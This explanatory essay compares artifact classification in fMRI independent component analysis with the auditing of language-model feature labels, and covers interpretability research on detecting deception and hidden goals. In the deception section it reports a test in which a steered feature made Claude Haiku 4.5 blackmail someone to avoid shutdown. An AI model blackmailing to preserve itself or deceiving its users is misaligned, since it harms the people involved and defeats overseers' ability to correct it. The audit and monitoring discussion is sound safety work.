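S₀ is the initial strength of the signal, and R is the rate at which it decays. Hemoglobin without oxygen makes the signal decay faster, so a change in blood oxygen alters R. Head movement and many scanner faults mainly alter S₀. For small changes,

ΔS/S ≈ ΔS₀/S₀ − ΔR · TE

A signal change due to blood oxygen therefore grows in proportion to the echo time, while a change in S₀ has the same relative effect at every echo. For example, if R falls by 0.5 per second, the signal rises by 0.75 percent at 15 milliseconds, 1.5 percent at 30 and 2.25 percent at 45, whereas if S₀ rises by 1.5 percent, the signal rises by 1.5 percent at all three. The method scores how well each component fits these two patterns and uses the scores to classify it.

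This test can contradict a rater's impression. A component may look exactly like a known network, but if its signal does not grow with echo time, blood oxygen is probably not its main source. Recording extra echoes takes time that the scanner could use for finer or more frequent images, and the test cannot be applied to the many existing scans that have only one echo. The extra echoes can also introduce an artifact. Griffanti and colleagues describe a component near the front of the brain that looks like signal on the map but arises because the image loses different amounts of signal at different echoes.

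A more fundamental objection is that blood oxygen is not the same as neural activity. Blood oxygen also varies in large veins. Slower or deeper breathing changes the carbon dioxide in the blood, which changes blood flow and oxygen throughout the brain. These fluctuations can pass the echo test because they are real changes in blood oxygen.

ICA used to find independent maps cannot isolate a fluctuation shared by the whole brain, so the effect of breathing spreads across all the signal components. Deleting individual components cannot remove it, even if every component is labeled correctly. Some researchers instead subtract the whole brain's average signal, but Griffanti and colleagues point out that this also removes any global brain activity.

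### Losing signal or keeping noise

Kochiyama (2005) compares removing real activity along with motion artifacts to throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Most guidelines put a high priority on avoiding this error. Griffanti and colleagues advise raters to treat a component as "innocent until proven guilty", because researchers usually care more about keeping good signal and can reduce some leftover noise later. FIX treats components that experts label "unknown" as signal. *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli* sorted 250 components per dataset into "good", "maybe" and "artifact", and likewise kept every "maybe".

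The FIX accuracy score, given in *Optimising neonatal fMRI data analysis*, makes this preference explicit:

accuracy = (3 × share of signal kept + share of artifacts removed)/4

A program would score 75 percent by keeping everything and 25 percent by removing everything. The preference for keeping signal is even stronger per component because signal components are rarer than artifacts. If a tenth of the components are signal, losing one lowers the score 27 times as much as keeping one artifact. To get the highest expected score, a user would keep any component with at least a 3.6 percent chance of being signal. This helps explain why the suggested FIX threshold is so far below 50.

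*Resting-State Functional Connectivity in the Infant Brain* points out that a component often contains both signal and noise, so removing it can delete some brain activity even if its label is right. Unfamiliar components may also be important. Griffanti and colleagues describe a study of eight people with epilepsy in which researchers automatically discarded standard types of noise and then inspected the remaining components. In seven of the eight people, they found a component that matched the epileptic activity located by an earlier analysis. A rule that kept only familiar resting-state networks could have discarded these components.

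The result also depends on how the software removes a component. Suppose a signal component has time course s, an artifact has time course n, and the two correlate at 0.5. Aggressive cleaning removes all the variance in the data that n can explain, so a voxel that follows s alone would lose 25 percent of its variance, although it contains no artifact. Non-aggressive cleaning fits s and n together and subtracts only the part assigned to n, so this voxel would lose nothing. But if ICA had mixed some head motion into s, that motion would stay in the data.

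Leftover noise can also seriously distort results. According to *Comparing resting state fMRI de-noising approaches using multi- and single-echo acquisitions*, head movements of less than half a millimeter can make nearby regions appear more strongly connected and distant regions less so. If patients move more than healthy volunteers, a study could mistake this pattern for an effect of their illness. Keeping uncertain components is therefore riskier when groups differ in how much they move.

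A rare artifact can also remain in a very large dataset. Griffanti and colleagues report that after FIX had cleaned 840 Human Connectome Project scans, a group analysis with 137 components contained only three artifacts. One came from a coil fault that affected a single scan.

Dodd and colleagues found that FIX mainly kept too many artifacts, while ICA-AROMA both kept artifacts and removed signal. Yet ICA-AROMA performed about as well as CICADA on most measures of motion in the cleaned data. Dodd and colleagues suggest that the components it misclassified may have had little effect. The share of correct labels is an imperfect guide to the quality of the cleaned scan because it counts weak and strong components equally.

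Measures of the cleaned data also have problems. In the scans with little motion, cleaning with any of the three programs strengthened the correlation between how much people moved and how connected their brains appeared. Dodd and colleagues note that this correlation was negative and might be genuine. They also measured success by how much better correlations survived inside gray matter than outside it. CICADA favors components that lie in gray matter, so its score on this measure partly reflects its own selection rule.

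### From brain signal to what a network does

A component that lies in gray matter, has a slow and smooth time course, and passes the echo test probably reflects brain activity. The artifact checks do not show what that activity is for, so researchers often infer this from the component's location. For example, if it covers the insula, which is active when people feel pain, they may conclude that the volunteer was in pain.

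Russell Poldrack analyzed this kind of argument, reverse inference, in a widely cited 2006 paper. Its strength follows from Bayes' rule:

P(pain | active) = P(active | pain) · P(pain) / P(active)

P(active) includes the times when the region is active without pain. Suppose that a region is active in 80 percent of painful situations and 40 percent of others, and that the prior probability of pain is 10 percent. Finding the region active raises that probability to only 18 percent. If the region were active in just 5 percent of other situations, the same finding would raise it to 64 percent. The region's selectivity matters most, and a researcher cannot learn it from studies of pain alone.

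Artifact classifiers don't identify a component's function. None of the measures that FIX computes describes what the volunteer was thinking or doing, so a score of 99 supports "this is a pain network" no more than "this is an attention network". Names such as "salience network" can make a hypothesis about function look like a description of the map.

An experiment provides better evidence because the researcher controls when the task changes. McKeown and colleagues' task-related component, for example, is good evidence that certain regions respond to the difference between color naming and the Stroop task. But the Stroop task involves reading a word, suppressing it and making more effort, any of which could explain the response. To link the component to suppression, a researcher would need a comparison task that requires the same reading and effort but no suppression.

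## How far can the label on a model feature be trusted?

Brain imagers take about 37 minutes to sort 100 components by hand. At that rate, one person working full time would need about a hundred years to label the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Language models therefore write most of the labels, and other language models usually check them. An auditor who relies on these labels infers what the model was doing from which features were active, which is the kind of reverse inference that Poldrack analyzed.

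### How a program labels a feature

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used pipeline. It runs the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then prompts another language model to describe each feature from 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the active tokens highlighted. This costs about $200 for a million features.

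To test the label, a scorer (also a language model) reads it and predicts the feature's activity in other passages. The main tests differ in what the scorer has to do.

| Test | Task for the scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is on every token | Correlation with the real activity |
| Detection | Say whether a passage activates the feature | Accuracy, or a similar measure |
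| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a passage are the active ones | Accuracy, or a similar measure |
| Intervention | Judge how well the label fits text written while the feature is amplified | Improvement over text written normally |

Guessing scores 0 in simulation and 0.5 in detection and fuzzing. A label that names the right word but not the contexts in which the feature responds to it can score well in fuzzing and poorly in detection.

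Many labels are based only on the passages where the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels describe those passages well but often fail to describe the rest, while labels based on all levels of activity can be too broad to be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that labels scored significantly lower on random text fragments than on a mixture that included the fragments where the feature was strongest. This matters for the Mythos Preview audit because its search flagged activations that were high for a transcript but could still have been much weaker than those in the top passages that supported the label.

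### How accurate and repeatable the scores are

Average scores vary widely. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained a detection accuracy of 0.90 for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, using 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to have sparse activity and 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary model. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the probability that the scorer ranks an active passage above an inactive one, and found averages between 0.655 and 0.688 for an SAE on Pythia 160M.

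The testing procedure affects these averages more than the type of SAE does, so they are not comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and computed the intraclass correlation of the features' detection scores. The correlation was 0.82 or higher when they reworded the labels and about 0.75 or higher when they changed the labeling model. When they drew a different random set of active passages, the correlation fell to 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on a larger model. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

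Part of this noise comes from small samples. An accuracy of 0.90 measured on 20 passages has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 on 100 passages. An auditor who cites only a few features can feasibly test each on hundreds of passages.

More passages will not help if the scorer can pass the test without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public collection of labeled features. The active passages were usually centered on the token where the feature was strongest. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, but the rule still scored 0.880 when the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random.

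The scorers rarely seemed to use this shortcut, so their scores may be valid, but the test cannot prove it. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best score that a rule can achieve without the label. Shuffling the labels among features is another null control. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it used the right labels and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. The labels clearly contained information, although a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance.

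### Plausible labels for random directions and untrained models

A label can describe a feature correctly even if the model does not use that feature as a unit. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the language model BERT, in work that Shi and colleagues review. Annotators who read the sentences that most strongly activated a single coordinate of BERT's activations found a pattern in 80 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for random directions and 14 percent for random sets of sentences. Sentences that lie close together in activation space tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction have something in common.

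Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar control on SAEs by fixing some of their parts at random values. In their strongest baseline, feature directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| Measure | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
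| Detecting a given concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training favors. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the feature directions completely, the variance explained dropped to 0.58 and the causal editing score dropped to about 0.6. Scores on the standard tests therefore do improve with learning, but much less than users of these tests might assume.

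In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. One was the model before its first training step. The other two replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of them kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. They trained SAEs on all of these, then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each.

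For the largest model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and random versions overlap, while the control with random inputs stays near chance. Some labels from the random models are vague, such as "nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts" for a feature that responds to the fragment "lat". Others are correct, such as the label for a feature of the untrained model that responds to the word "papers". A random network still receives the same vector each time "papers" appears, so an SAE can find the word in its activations even though the network has learned nothing.

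Earlier experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers found that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap was also larger in the small models they tested, and that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way words are. They did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, and that some of these features also had accurate labels. The random models had few such features.

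In an audit, the finding most weakens labels that name a single word. A random network is unlikely to produce a feature that responds to many different descriptions of guilt. But Bolukbasi's random directions and Korznikov's baselines show that, even in a trained model, a feature can respond to a broad, readable pattern without being one of the model's own concepts.

### Testing a label against its rivals

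Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity.) The simplest alternative is that a random network would have given an equally good result. The researcher applies the same method to B random versions of the network and computes

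p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (0.048), so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5 percent level. A real but modest effect could easily fail this test. Correcting for testing all 12 of BERT's layers would require at least 239 random versions.

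Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar" and want tests against more meaningful alternatives. For the "guilt and shame" feature in the Mythos Preview audit, one alternative is that it responds to admitting a departure from instructions. An auditor could write texts for which the two labels make different predictions:

| Text | If the feature tracks guilt | If it tracks admitted departures |
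|---|---|---|
| Someone is ashamed of having forgotten a birthday | Active | Inactive |
| A technician calmly notes that a step was skipped because a tool was missing | Inactive | Active |

More top passages would not settle the question if guilt and admitted departures appear together in most of them. This approach can only rule out the alternatives someone thinks of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. It found 85 different subnetworks that did this perfectly. It also used interventions to test two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed perfectly. A large language model presumably allows many more.

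### Deception and text about deception

Precision and recall measure how well a feature detects a concept. Precision is the share of the feature's activations in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which the feature is active. Suppose a model deceives its user in 10 of 1,000 transcripts and discusses deception innocently in another 100. A feature that is active in exactly those 110 transcripts has a recall of 100 percent for real deception but a precision of about 9 percent.

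The usual label scores would not reveal this problem, because labelers mostly see ordinary text that the model is reading, where "deception" describes both kinds of passage well. To measure precision for an audit, someone has to collect activations from transcripts in which the model acts and judge each one without seeing the label.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes several features related to desperation that were most active on similar passages and had similar effects on the next word. The researchers tested these features on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one of them made the model blackmail when strengthened. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for talking about it.

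Low precision matters more when auditors monitor many features. If each of 20 independent features flags any transcript above its own 99th percentile, the share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Related features often flag the same transcripts, so the share of transcripts flagged could be anywhere between 1 and 20 percent. If the features were independent, the auditor would have to raise each threshold to about the 99.95th percentile to keep the share at 1 percent. Only five transcripts in a calibration set of 10,000 lie above that point, so the estimate of the threshold would be uncertain.

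Reviewing flagged transcripts can remove most false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and the 20 features flag eight of them along with about 1,820 ordinary ones. Fewer than one in 200 flagged transcripts contains misconduct. If reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms, about 18 remain alongside the eight real cases, few enough to investigate.

But reviewers never see the two cases that no feature flagged. A random check of 500 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 12 percent chance of including either one. Reviewers also cannot confirm a claim about the model's internal state, such as guilt, if the transcript contains no evidence about it.

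### Why a silent feature is weak evidence

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the recall of features, using the first letters of words as a test case. One feature in a Gemma Scope SAE seems to respond to words that begin with S. But it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell, and a feature for "short" is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The pressure for sparsity causes it, as with the "blue square" feature in the earlier example. Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can build the direction for S into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature inactive. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. After they removed the S direction from that feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore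 using the word's first letter while the feature labeled for that letter was inactive.

In an artificial example, a general concept was present in 25 percent of samples and a special case of it in 5 percent. The SAE's feature for the general concept was active in every sample that contained the concept, except those with the special case, and in no others. So it had perfect precision but missed a fifth of the concept's occurrences.

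Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have high precision and low recall in identifying a token's first letter, and those with many tended to have the reverse. No SAE matched a probe trained directly on the letters. The nested dictionaries described earlier reduce absorption on this task.

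Absorption is more dangerous than random misses because its gaps are systematic. Suppose a deception feature misses 32 percent of relevant tokens. If the misses were random and independent, an episode with five relevant tokens would go undetected only 0.3 percent of the time. But if the feature never activates on one type of deception, such as invented test results, it will miss every episode of that type.

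A high detection score does not rule this out. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. Suppose a scorer using the label correctly classifies 90 percent of active passages and 90 percent of inactive ones. Among a million passages, 100 of them active, it would pick out 90 active passages and about 100,000 inactive ones. Some of those inactive passages would be the scorer's mistakes, and others might be real instances of what the label describes, on which the feature failed to activate. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages cannot distinguish the two.

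Measuring recall requires starting from the concept rather than the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this by having a language model write five texts that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passes if the first group has higher average activity. This test is too weak for an audit, because a label can pass even if its feature responds strongly to only one of the first five texts. Reporting how many of the texts activated the feature, separately for each type of deception, would be more informative.

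If auditors can collect labeled examples of a concept, they can also train a probe on them. A probe avoids the gaps that an SAE's sparsity causes, but it can only detect what its examples represent, and it may detect information that the model never uses.

### What steering and ablation show

Causal tests address that last problem. Ablation removes a feature's contribution to test whether the model's behavior in a particular setting depends on it. Steering tests whether strengthening the feature is enough to change the behavior. Neither test alone shows why the behavior changed.

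The result may also depend on the question asked. In another experiment from the same updates, Anthropic examined two features that both seemed to represent green. When researchers asked Claude for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "green" to "red", but the second feature did not affect the answer. When they asked for the color code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Both labels were too general, and an auditor who tested only the first question would have wrongly concluded that the second feature had no effect.

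Anthropic then collected ten groups of similar-looking features, in each of which only one affected the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify that feature from the features' top passages. The correct feature's average rank was 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved this to 0.355. Anthropic chose features that were hard to tell apart, so these numbers do not apply to features in general, but they show that labels based on top passages can be nearly useless for predicting effects on behavior.

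A feature can also have a low detection score even though its effect is simple. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It scored only 0.6 because the passages that activate it are hard to describe.

A causal test also needs controls of the same strength, because almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes. A random direction of the same length shows the effect of disturbance alone. A better control is another feature that is active about equally often, and the best is one with a similar label, as in Anthropic's groups. If a "deception" feature makes the model lie, but a "secrecy" feature of the same strength does so equally often, the experiment does not support the more specific label, "deception".

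*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much a control can change the conclusion. Its experiments tested attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. Removing five heads from a Qwen model cut the probability of a correct answer in clock-time arithmetic to roughly 15 percent of its original value, and did much less damage to other tasks. Restoring the most important head while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. The heads therefore seemed to carry the instruction to add or subtract.

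Quirke then moved the heads' activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and the answer to the addition problem became about 3.4 times as likely. This effect was not specific to the operation, because the corresponding increase was about 3.8 times in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The heads were carrying something about the whole prompt.

Even a well-controlled effect does not show that a feature is one of the model's own units. The causal-editing test in the table above changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. SAEs with random parts did as well as trained ones on this test, probably because it allows a useful combination to be chosen from tens of thousands of features.

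### What counts as an artifact in a language model?

In a brain scan, signals from heartbeats and scanner faults are artifacts because they are not neural activity. Everything in a language model's activations is part of its computation, so whether a feature is an artifact depends more on the claim the auditor wants to make than it does in brain imaging. For example, a feature for the word "papers" is an artifact in a study of what the model has learned, even though it would be a correct result in a study of vocabulary.

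| Origin | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | A single-word feature in an untrained model | Repeat the analysis on random versions of the model |
| Extreme activations | A feature that responds to the first token, whatever it is | Move the same text to another position |
| The SAE's training | A gap caused by absorption, or a feature that does not return | Use concepts with known answers, and retrain |
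| The labeling | A pattern that the top passages share by chance | Test on new text, with shuffled and rival labels |

The second row is the closest to a scanner fault. Chen notes that the first token of a text often has very large activations, and that an SAE trained with a start marker can misread an ordinary first word if users leave the marker out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also has a useful design for the last row, in which two language models label features and test each other's labels on separate texts, including passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

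None of these checks fully matches the echo-time test in multi-echo ICA, because no physical law predicts how a genuine feature should behave. Steering comes closest because the researcher can vary its strength and observe the response, but can seldom predict from the label what that response should be. In the Mythos Preview audit, both suppressing and strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the model's search for credentials.

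Testing on cases with known answers is a more practical substitute. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Tests on artificial data can reveal such failures but don't measure how well a particular label works in a real model.

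Wu and Che used planted objectives to test whether their atlas could expose a hidden goal, and a developer could use them to measure the precision and recall of feature labels. The developer would train 20 copies of a model to deceive in different ways, choose the relevant features before looking at the results, and count how many of the deceptions activate them. Running the same prompts on the original model would give the false-alarm rate. If the features detected all 20 deceptions, the developer could claim a detection rate of at least 86 percent with 95 percent confidence, and if they detected 16, at least 60 percent. Those figures would apply only to deceptions like the planted ones, so the set should include rare and subtle cases as well as obvious ones.

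## Did brain imaging's good practices become standards, and did that prevent errors?

By 2014, brain imagers had software for running ICA repeatedly, estimating the number of components and separating out artifacts, but no rule required them to use it. Good practice spread through written guidelines, the default settings of popular programs, and large public datasets that one team had already processed.

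### What the guidelines ask of an ICA study

*Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) gave authors an early checklist. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a professional society, later set up a committee, COBIDAS, to write a fuller one. The committee's report, *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016), lists more than 100 items. In May 2016, 96 percent of the society's members who voted on the report supported it, and a journal published a shorter version in 2017. Calhoun, whose group develops GIFT, and Beckmann, who developed MELODIC, the ICA program in FSL, advised the committee on statistics.

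The items on ICA cover all three decisions that the analyst has to make, and the committee marked them as mandatory.

| Decision | What the paper must report | What the items do not require |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | The number, or the method that estimated it | Results at any other number |
| Stability | How the researchers combined several runs, if they did more than one | A second run, or a stability index |
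| Labels | How they sorted the components, how many they analyzed, and why those | Any measure of how often the labels are wrong |

The right-hand column is long because Nichols and colleagues prescribed methods only where they thought the field had settled on good ones. They describe ICA methods as less consolidated than the standard approach, which fits a regression at every voxel. They say they do not want the lists to become inflexible requirements for publication, but they consider a paper incomplete without the mandatory items. A researcher can therefore satisfy every ICA item with a single run and an arbitrary number of components, as long as the paper reports both.

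### How many papers comply

Researchers followed the earlier checklist poorly. Guo, Parlar and colleagues (2014), in *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, scored 100 randomly chosen articles from six leading journals on 83 items adapted from the 2008 guidelines. The median article reported 51 percent of the items, and the best reported 78 percent. Of the 100 articles, 97 described the statistical model used for group data. None gave the effect size for a negative finding, which readers need to tell whether there was no effect or the study was too small to detect one.

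Those articles date from 2010 and 2011, before COBIDAS. *A Window Into the State of the Science* covers 919 MRI studies published in 2019. Only 31 percent of them explained why imaging data were missing, and 19 percent identified the population to which the results should apply. The two surveys scored different items, so we can't tell from them whether reporting improved. Authors also seem to gain little from filling in a checklist, since the later survey found that papers with fuller reporting were cited no more often over two years, whereas papers with larger samples were cited more.

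Following the standards takes extra work. *Age-preserved semantic memory and the CRUNCH effect* aimed to comply with COBIDAS but did not complete the full list, because that would have required steps such as collecting the volunteers' IQ scores. One psychiatry journal, JAACAP, instead offers a *COBIDAS Short Table*, which keeps a line for ICA and the number of components.

These surveys cover fMRI in general and give no compliance rate for ICA studies. The thought-suppression experiment by Aso and colleagues, published a month after the COBIDAS vote, shows what a fairly complete ICA report can look like. The paper gives the algorithm, the number of components and the number of reruns. It treats a component as a suspected artifact if its slow fluctuations have less than 3.5 times the power of its fast ones. But the methods section does not say how stable a component had to be. The paper also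 contains an error that readers can spot only because it reports the counts. The abstract mentions 20 valid components, but the results mention 19, which is the number left after discarding 11 of 30.

### Four failures that pushed the field toward reform

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested about 8,000 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, and 16 passed. Chance alone would produce about eight if the test's assumptions held exactly. A human scan can involve 100,000 tests, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that this threshold would produce up to 100 false positives. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the salmon's activity disappeared. Méloux and colleagues point out that failing to make this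 correction is a simple oversight with a known remedy.

In the same year, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described a less obvious error, which is to select data and then test the selection on the same data. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and a researcher picks the 1 percent with the strongest response, the average response of those voxels will be about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, but close to zero in a new scan. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five prominent journals in 2008 and found at least one such circular analysis in 42 percent of them. COBIDAS now advises authors not to give p-values for a region they selected this way.

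The third failure was in a test that most researchers believed was already corrected. In a cluster test, the researcher keeps every voxel above a cluster-forming threshold, then checks whether the connected patches are larger than chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, took public scans of 499 resting people, analyzed them as if the people had been doing a task, and repeated this for 3 million random groups. Because there was no task, any activation was false, and no more than 5 percent of the analyses should have found any. Tests of single voxels stayed within that limit, but cluster tests often exceeded it, with error rates of up to 70 percent.

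Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster tests fail only when the cluster-forming threshold is lenient, as the underlying theory predicts. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added in a commentary that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans. Both replies narrow the conditions under which the tests fail without removing the problem.

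The original paper also overstated how many studies its results affected. It said they cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Nichols later explained that this was the total number of fMRI studies in existence. The corrected sentence, published in NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that at least 10 percent of fMRI studies had used the most problematic version of the test.

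The last case involved no obvious mistake. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams analyzed the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team reported whether the data supported nine hypotheses, fixed in advance, about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams chose the same workflow. The share of teams answering yes was 84 percent for one hypothesis, about 6 percent for each of three others, and between 21 and 37 percent for the remaining five. Some teams reached opposite conclusions even though their brain maps were highly correlated before they applied a threshold.

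### Which of these failures concern ICA

None of the four came from an ICA study, but the first two can easily occur in one. A researcher might run ICA with 30 components, pick the one that follows the task most closely, and report its p-value from the same scans. If no component is related to the task and the 30 tests are independent, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

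An auditor makes the same error on a larger scale if they search thousands of features for the one most active in a suspicious transcript and then cite that activity as evidence about the transcript.

The cluster tests have a narrower connection with ICA, through artifact removal. In their follow-up, Eklund and colleagues also examined a permutation test, which estimates the effect of chance by randomly flipping the signs of the volunteers' results. The test had been unreliable in some datasets, but it reached the intended error rate in all of them once the researchers made it two-sided and cleaned the scans with FIX. An ICA practice thus repaired part of a general statistical problem. The 70-team study provides no direct evidence about ICA, but ICA users have at least as much freedom as those teams had, since they must also choose a model order and label the components.

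### What advice changed and what defaults changed

Formal correction for multiple tests became much more common in brain imaging studies. Of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41 percent reported no such correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that only about 4 percent of 388 papers from 2017 lacked one. The dead salmon study, new journal policies and stricter reviewers probably all contributed. The samples differ somewhat, since Yeung included only studies with a task, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

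Advice had less effect on how researchers corrected. Specialists had recommended a cluster-forming threshold of 0.001 since at least 2014. This was the default in SPM, one of the main analysis packages, while FSL's default had long been about 0.01. In Yeung's survey, 71 percent of the studies that used SPM had a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with 23 percent of those that used FSL. The default may not explain the whole gap, since laboratories differ in more than their software, but there is no obvious scientific reason why FSL users would need a threshold ten times as lenient. Many of the surveyed studies must have been under way before *Cluster failure* appeared, so the survey came too early to measure that paper's full effect.

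Reviewers can easily see whether a paper corrects for multiple tests, but they need some expertise to judge a cluster-forming threshold. That may be why pressure from colleagues got researchers to correct for multiple tests but not to stop using the default threshold.

Something similar seems to have happened with ICA. COBIDAS includes sample descriptions of typical analyses, which authors can adapt. Those for GIFT's standard analyses include ICASSO and selection of the best of ten runs, but no method for choosing the number of components. Those for MELODIC's include automatic selection of the number but no reruns. A laboratory that followed its program's usual procedure would therefore have either checked stability or estimated the number of components, depending on the program. Defaults spread mistakes as well as good practice. For example, the default automatic estimates gave Majeed and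 Avison many times more components than their stability test did.

A processed public dataset has even more influence, because its users inherit decisions without noticing that they were choices. Anyone who downloads the Human Connectome Project's cleaned resting scans accepts FIX and the labels used to train it. UK Biobank also cleans its scans with FIX. It distributes networks from a 25-component decomposition, after discarding 4 components as artifacts, and from a 100-component decomposition, after discarding 45. Few users could do this work as well themselves.

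Rules were much less successful at getting researchers to share data at all. According to *Data management and sharing in neuroimaging*, the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* began requiring authors to deposit their scans in 2000 and dropped the requirement by 2006. Preparing the data was laborious, and no common standards existed for organizing them. Support for sharing has since grown, and many tools now make it easier.

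### Testing methods on data with known answers

The salmon and the resting scans exposed errors because researchers knew there was no effect to find. Simulated data can also expose errors because the right answer is known. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a 2018 challenge in which research groups analyzed the same simulated PET dataset. Their results differed even though the simulation left them fewer choices than a real study would. The 70-team study used real scans, for which the right answer was unknown, so it showed that the teams disagreed but not which of them were wrong.

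Exposing an error does not ensure that anyone corrects it. Eklund's group had published very similar results years before *Cluster failure*, as Discover notes, but they attracted little attention. *Cluster failure*, which did attract attention, appeared in a more prestigious journal and included an alarming figure that its authors had to withdraw.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, including Calhoun, 2026) describes a system that automatically enforces good practice when AI agents carry out brain-imaging studies, from the question to the written report. Before the agent sees any results, the system locks a plan that states the hypothesis, the data and the criteria for success. Fixed rules then check whether the finding survives correction for every test tried, whether differences between scanners could explain it, whether the sample was large enough, whether other reasonable analyses agree,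 and whether the effect appears again in new people.

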